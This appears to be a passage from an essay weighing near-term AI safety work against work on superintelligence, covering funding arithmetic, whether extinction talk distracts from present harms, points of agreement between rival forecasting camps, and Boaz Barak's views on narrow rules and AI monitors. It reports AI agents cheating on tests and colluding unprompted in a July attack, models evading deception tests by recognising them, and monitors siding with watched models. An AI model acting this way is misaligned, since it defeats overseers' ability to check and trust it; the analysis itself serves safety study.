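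Safety work aimed at superintelligence can also benefit near-term systems. Some researchers began reading AI systems' reasoning because they feared deceptive superintelligence, but the same method could catch today's agents cheating. If half the benefit transfers in each direction, work on superintelligence again takes priority.

In general, if near-term work saves N lives directly and work on superintelligence saves S, near-term work is better when it captures a share of the second benefit greater than

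1 − N/S.

With the original numbers, the share that transfers has to exceed 37.5 per cent for near-term work to come first. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the share has to be almost 94 per cent. Much of the disagreement about priorities comes from different estimates of this chance, because people who think it is very high will favour working on the danger directly unless transfer is nearly perfect, while people who think it is below about 0.6 per cent will favour near-term work even with no transfer.

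Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a basis for policy. Insurers can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there are no comparable cases or exact models for AI catastrophe. Estimates often differ by factors of ten or more, and for some policies nobody knows whether the effect would be good or bad. They also point out that people disagree about how bad extinction would be, for instance about whether to count everyone who might have lived later. These objections are fair, as the table shows, and they are a good reason to ignore the totals. But anyone who divides a budget without a calculation still makes assumptions about transfer and probability that nobody else can check.

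The calculation also makes the choice look more one-sided than it is, because the first unit of effort usually achieves more than later ones. If each further unit of work on superintelligence saves 20 per cent fewer lives than the last, the first four save 800, 640, 512 and 410. Even with no transfer, the fourth unit would do more good if it were instead the first unit spent on near-term systems, so a sensible budget would fund both.

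It may also be worth funding research to find out which numbers are right. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research on catastrophic misalignment might do the same.

Research on transfer could be valuable for the same reason. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that nothing transfers and that 80 per cent does. Near-term work then saves either 500 or 1,140 lives, an average of 820, which is slightly more than the 800 saved by the alternative. A funder who knew how much transfers could choose the alternative in the first case and near-term work in the second, saving an average of 970. Knowing could therefore save up to 150 more lives for every unit of effort still to be spent, so studies like Engels's could be worthwhile even if they save nobody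 directly.

### Do stories of doom distract people?

Some critics say that near-term work deserves more support and also that talk of extinction draws support away from it. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that such talk encourages a race between countries and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate, at the expense of people dealing with harms that AI already causes. But the effects on public concern, funding and lawmakers' time are separate, and each needs its own evidence.

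The best evidence on whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms is about public concern. In three online experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described present harms such as discrimination or misinformation, and some described benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

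This counts against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. The experiments are less informative about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants saw only a few headlines. They are also less informative about funding, because people can report being very worried about everything on a questionnaire, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two projects.

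Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk about extinction distracts from present harms into premises. For each supposed effect of such talk, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms. One supposed effect is more investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding as interest in extinction grew. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that work on present harms and work on extinction may compete to some extent. For example, money spent on removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

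One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he isn't neutral. Their conclusion is also stronger than their funding evidence supports, because even if funding for ethics continued to grow, it might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. Researchers could test this by finding foundations that took up existential risk in a particular year and comparing how their giving to other AI causes changed afterward with the change at similar foundations that didn't.

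Publication figures suggest that both sides may be arguing over a small part of AI research funding. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that only about 2 per cent of AI research papers concerned safety, even on a broad definition. If that share rose to 3 per cent, near-term work could grow by half without taking anything from work on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise how that small share is used. They think safety researchers concentrate on what models could do and know remarkably little about how criminals actually use them.

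California's record is some evidence on whether catastrophic risk takes lawmakers' time away from present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians still pay attention to present harms. A year later he signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. California therefore found time for both, although counting laws can't show what a committee would have done with the hours it spent on SB 53. In Washington, where even shared proposals such as auditing hadn't led to action, the main problem seems to be that lawmakers act on neither danger, rather than that one crowds out the other.

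### What the rivals agree on

In July 2025, people from both camps, including some of the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" writers, met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The two groups then wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

The two groups agreed on eleven points, several of which concern what to do now. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. No current AI should have independent control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. Developers should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors examine them, and governments need their own experts. The groups also agreed that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous.

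They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached strong AGI, meaning it could do virtually everything the best humans can. But if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, they expected the results would not be normal at all. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

Some of these shared predictions have held up poorly. The essay predicted that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and wouldn't work independently for long periods, but some of OpenAI's agents ran for days in July 2026. It also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. When rivals agree on a forecast, it doesn't depend on one side's assumptions, but both sides can still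 be wrong.

Both groups want ways of controlling AI that work even if its goals are wrong, but they still disagree about whether such controls would hold against a much more capable AI. Their disagreement has little effect on what either group would do this year. It matters more for funding that takes many years to produce results, because only *AI 2027* holds that the first three kinds of resilience would leave the main problem unsolved.

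### Rules for risks that somebody can measure

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts that AI might go catastrophically wrong but distrusts broad restrictions. He wants restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". He set out his view in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory on 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

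His reason is that preventing one disaster can help cause another. He groups bad futures into families, including misuse, loss of control, and a few people seizing power. Limiting AI to a few trusted organisations, for example, may help prevent misuse, but it also gives those organisations enormous power.

In one of his stories, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only the laboratories and the armed forces can use the best systems. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it is far enough ahead to strike first. The story illustrates a risk that a study of terrorism alone would leave out, that a restriction that looked cautious could make war more likely, though it isn't evidence that this would happen.

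Barak wants models to refuse dangerous questions about biological weapons, mainly to gain time. He expects those refusals to stop working eventually because open models keep improving, and he wants people to use the time to screen DNA orders and detect new viruses early. He doesn't reject a pause in AI development, and thinks the best reason for one would be to let safety research catch up. But he doubts that inspectors could easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.

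Barak's approach is weakest for dangers that are hard to measure. If a rule takes effect when a model deceives its testers in more than 1 per cent of trials, a model that recognises the trials will never trigger it. Barak agrees that tests for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own long-term aims, will get harder as models improve, and he can't rule out that scheming will emerge. He recommends monitoring models throughout their training to catch scheming while a model is still bad at hiding it.

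He is fairly optimistic because he thinks present models show only "bounded misalignment". They may cheat at a task or ignore common sense, but they don't pretend to do the task while working towards something unrelated. If that is right, people can use AI to watch AI. If each monitor misses 20 per cent of violations and their mistakes are independent, three monitors together miss only 0.8 per cent (0.2³). But adding monitors doesn't help if they all side with the model they are watching.

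The July attack fits his description in one respect, since the agents' cheating was about the tests they had to pass. But it is also worrying, because hundreds of agents with separate tasks worked together without anyone asking them to. A monitor might not join in, because it has a different job, whereas those agents were mostly copies of one model in the same situation. Researchers could test this by letting agents message the model that monitors them and counting how often it then fails to report what they do.
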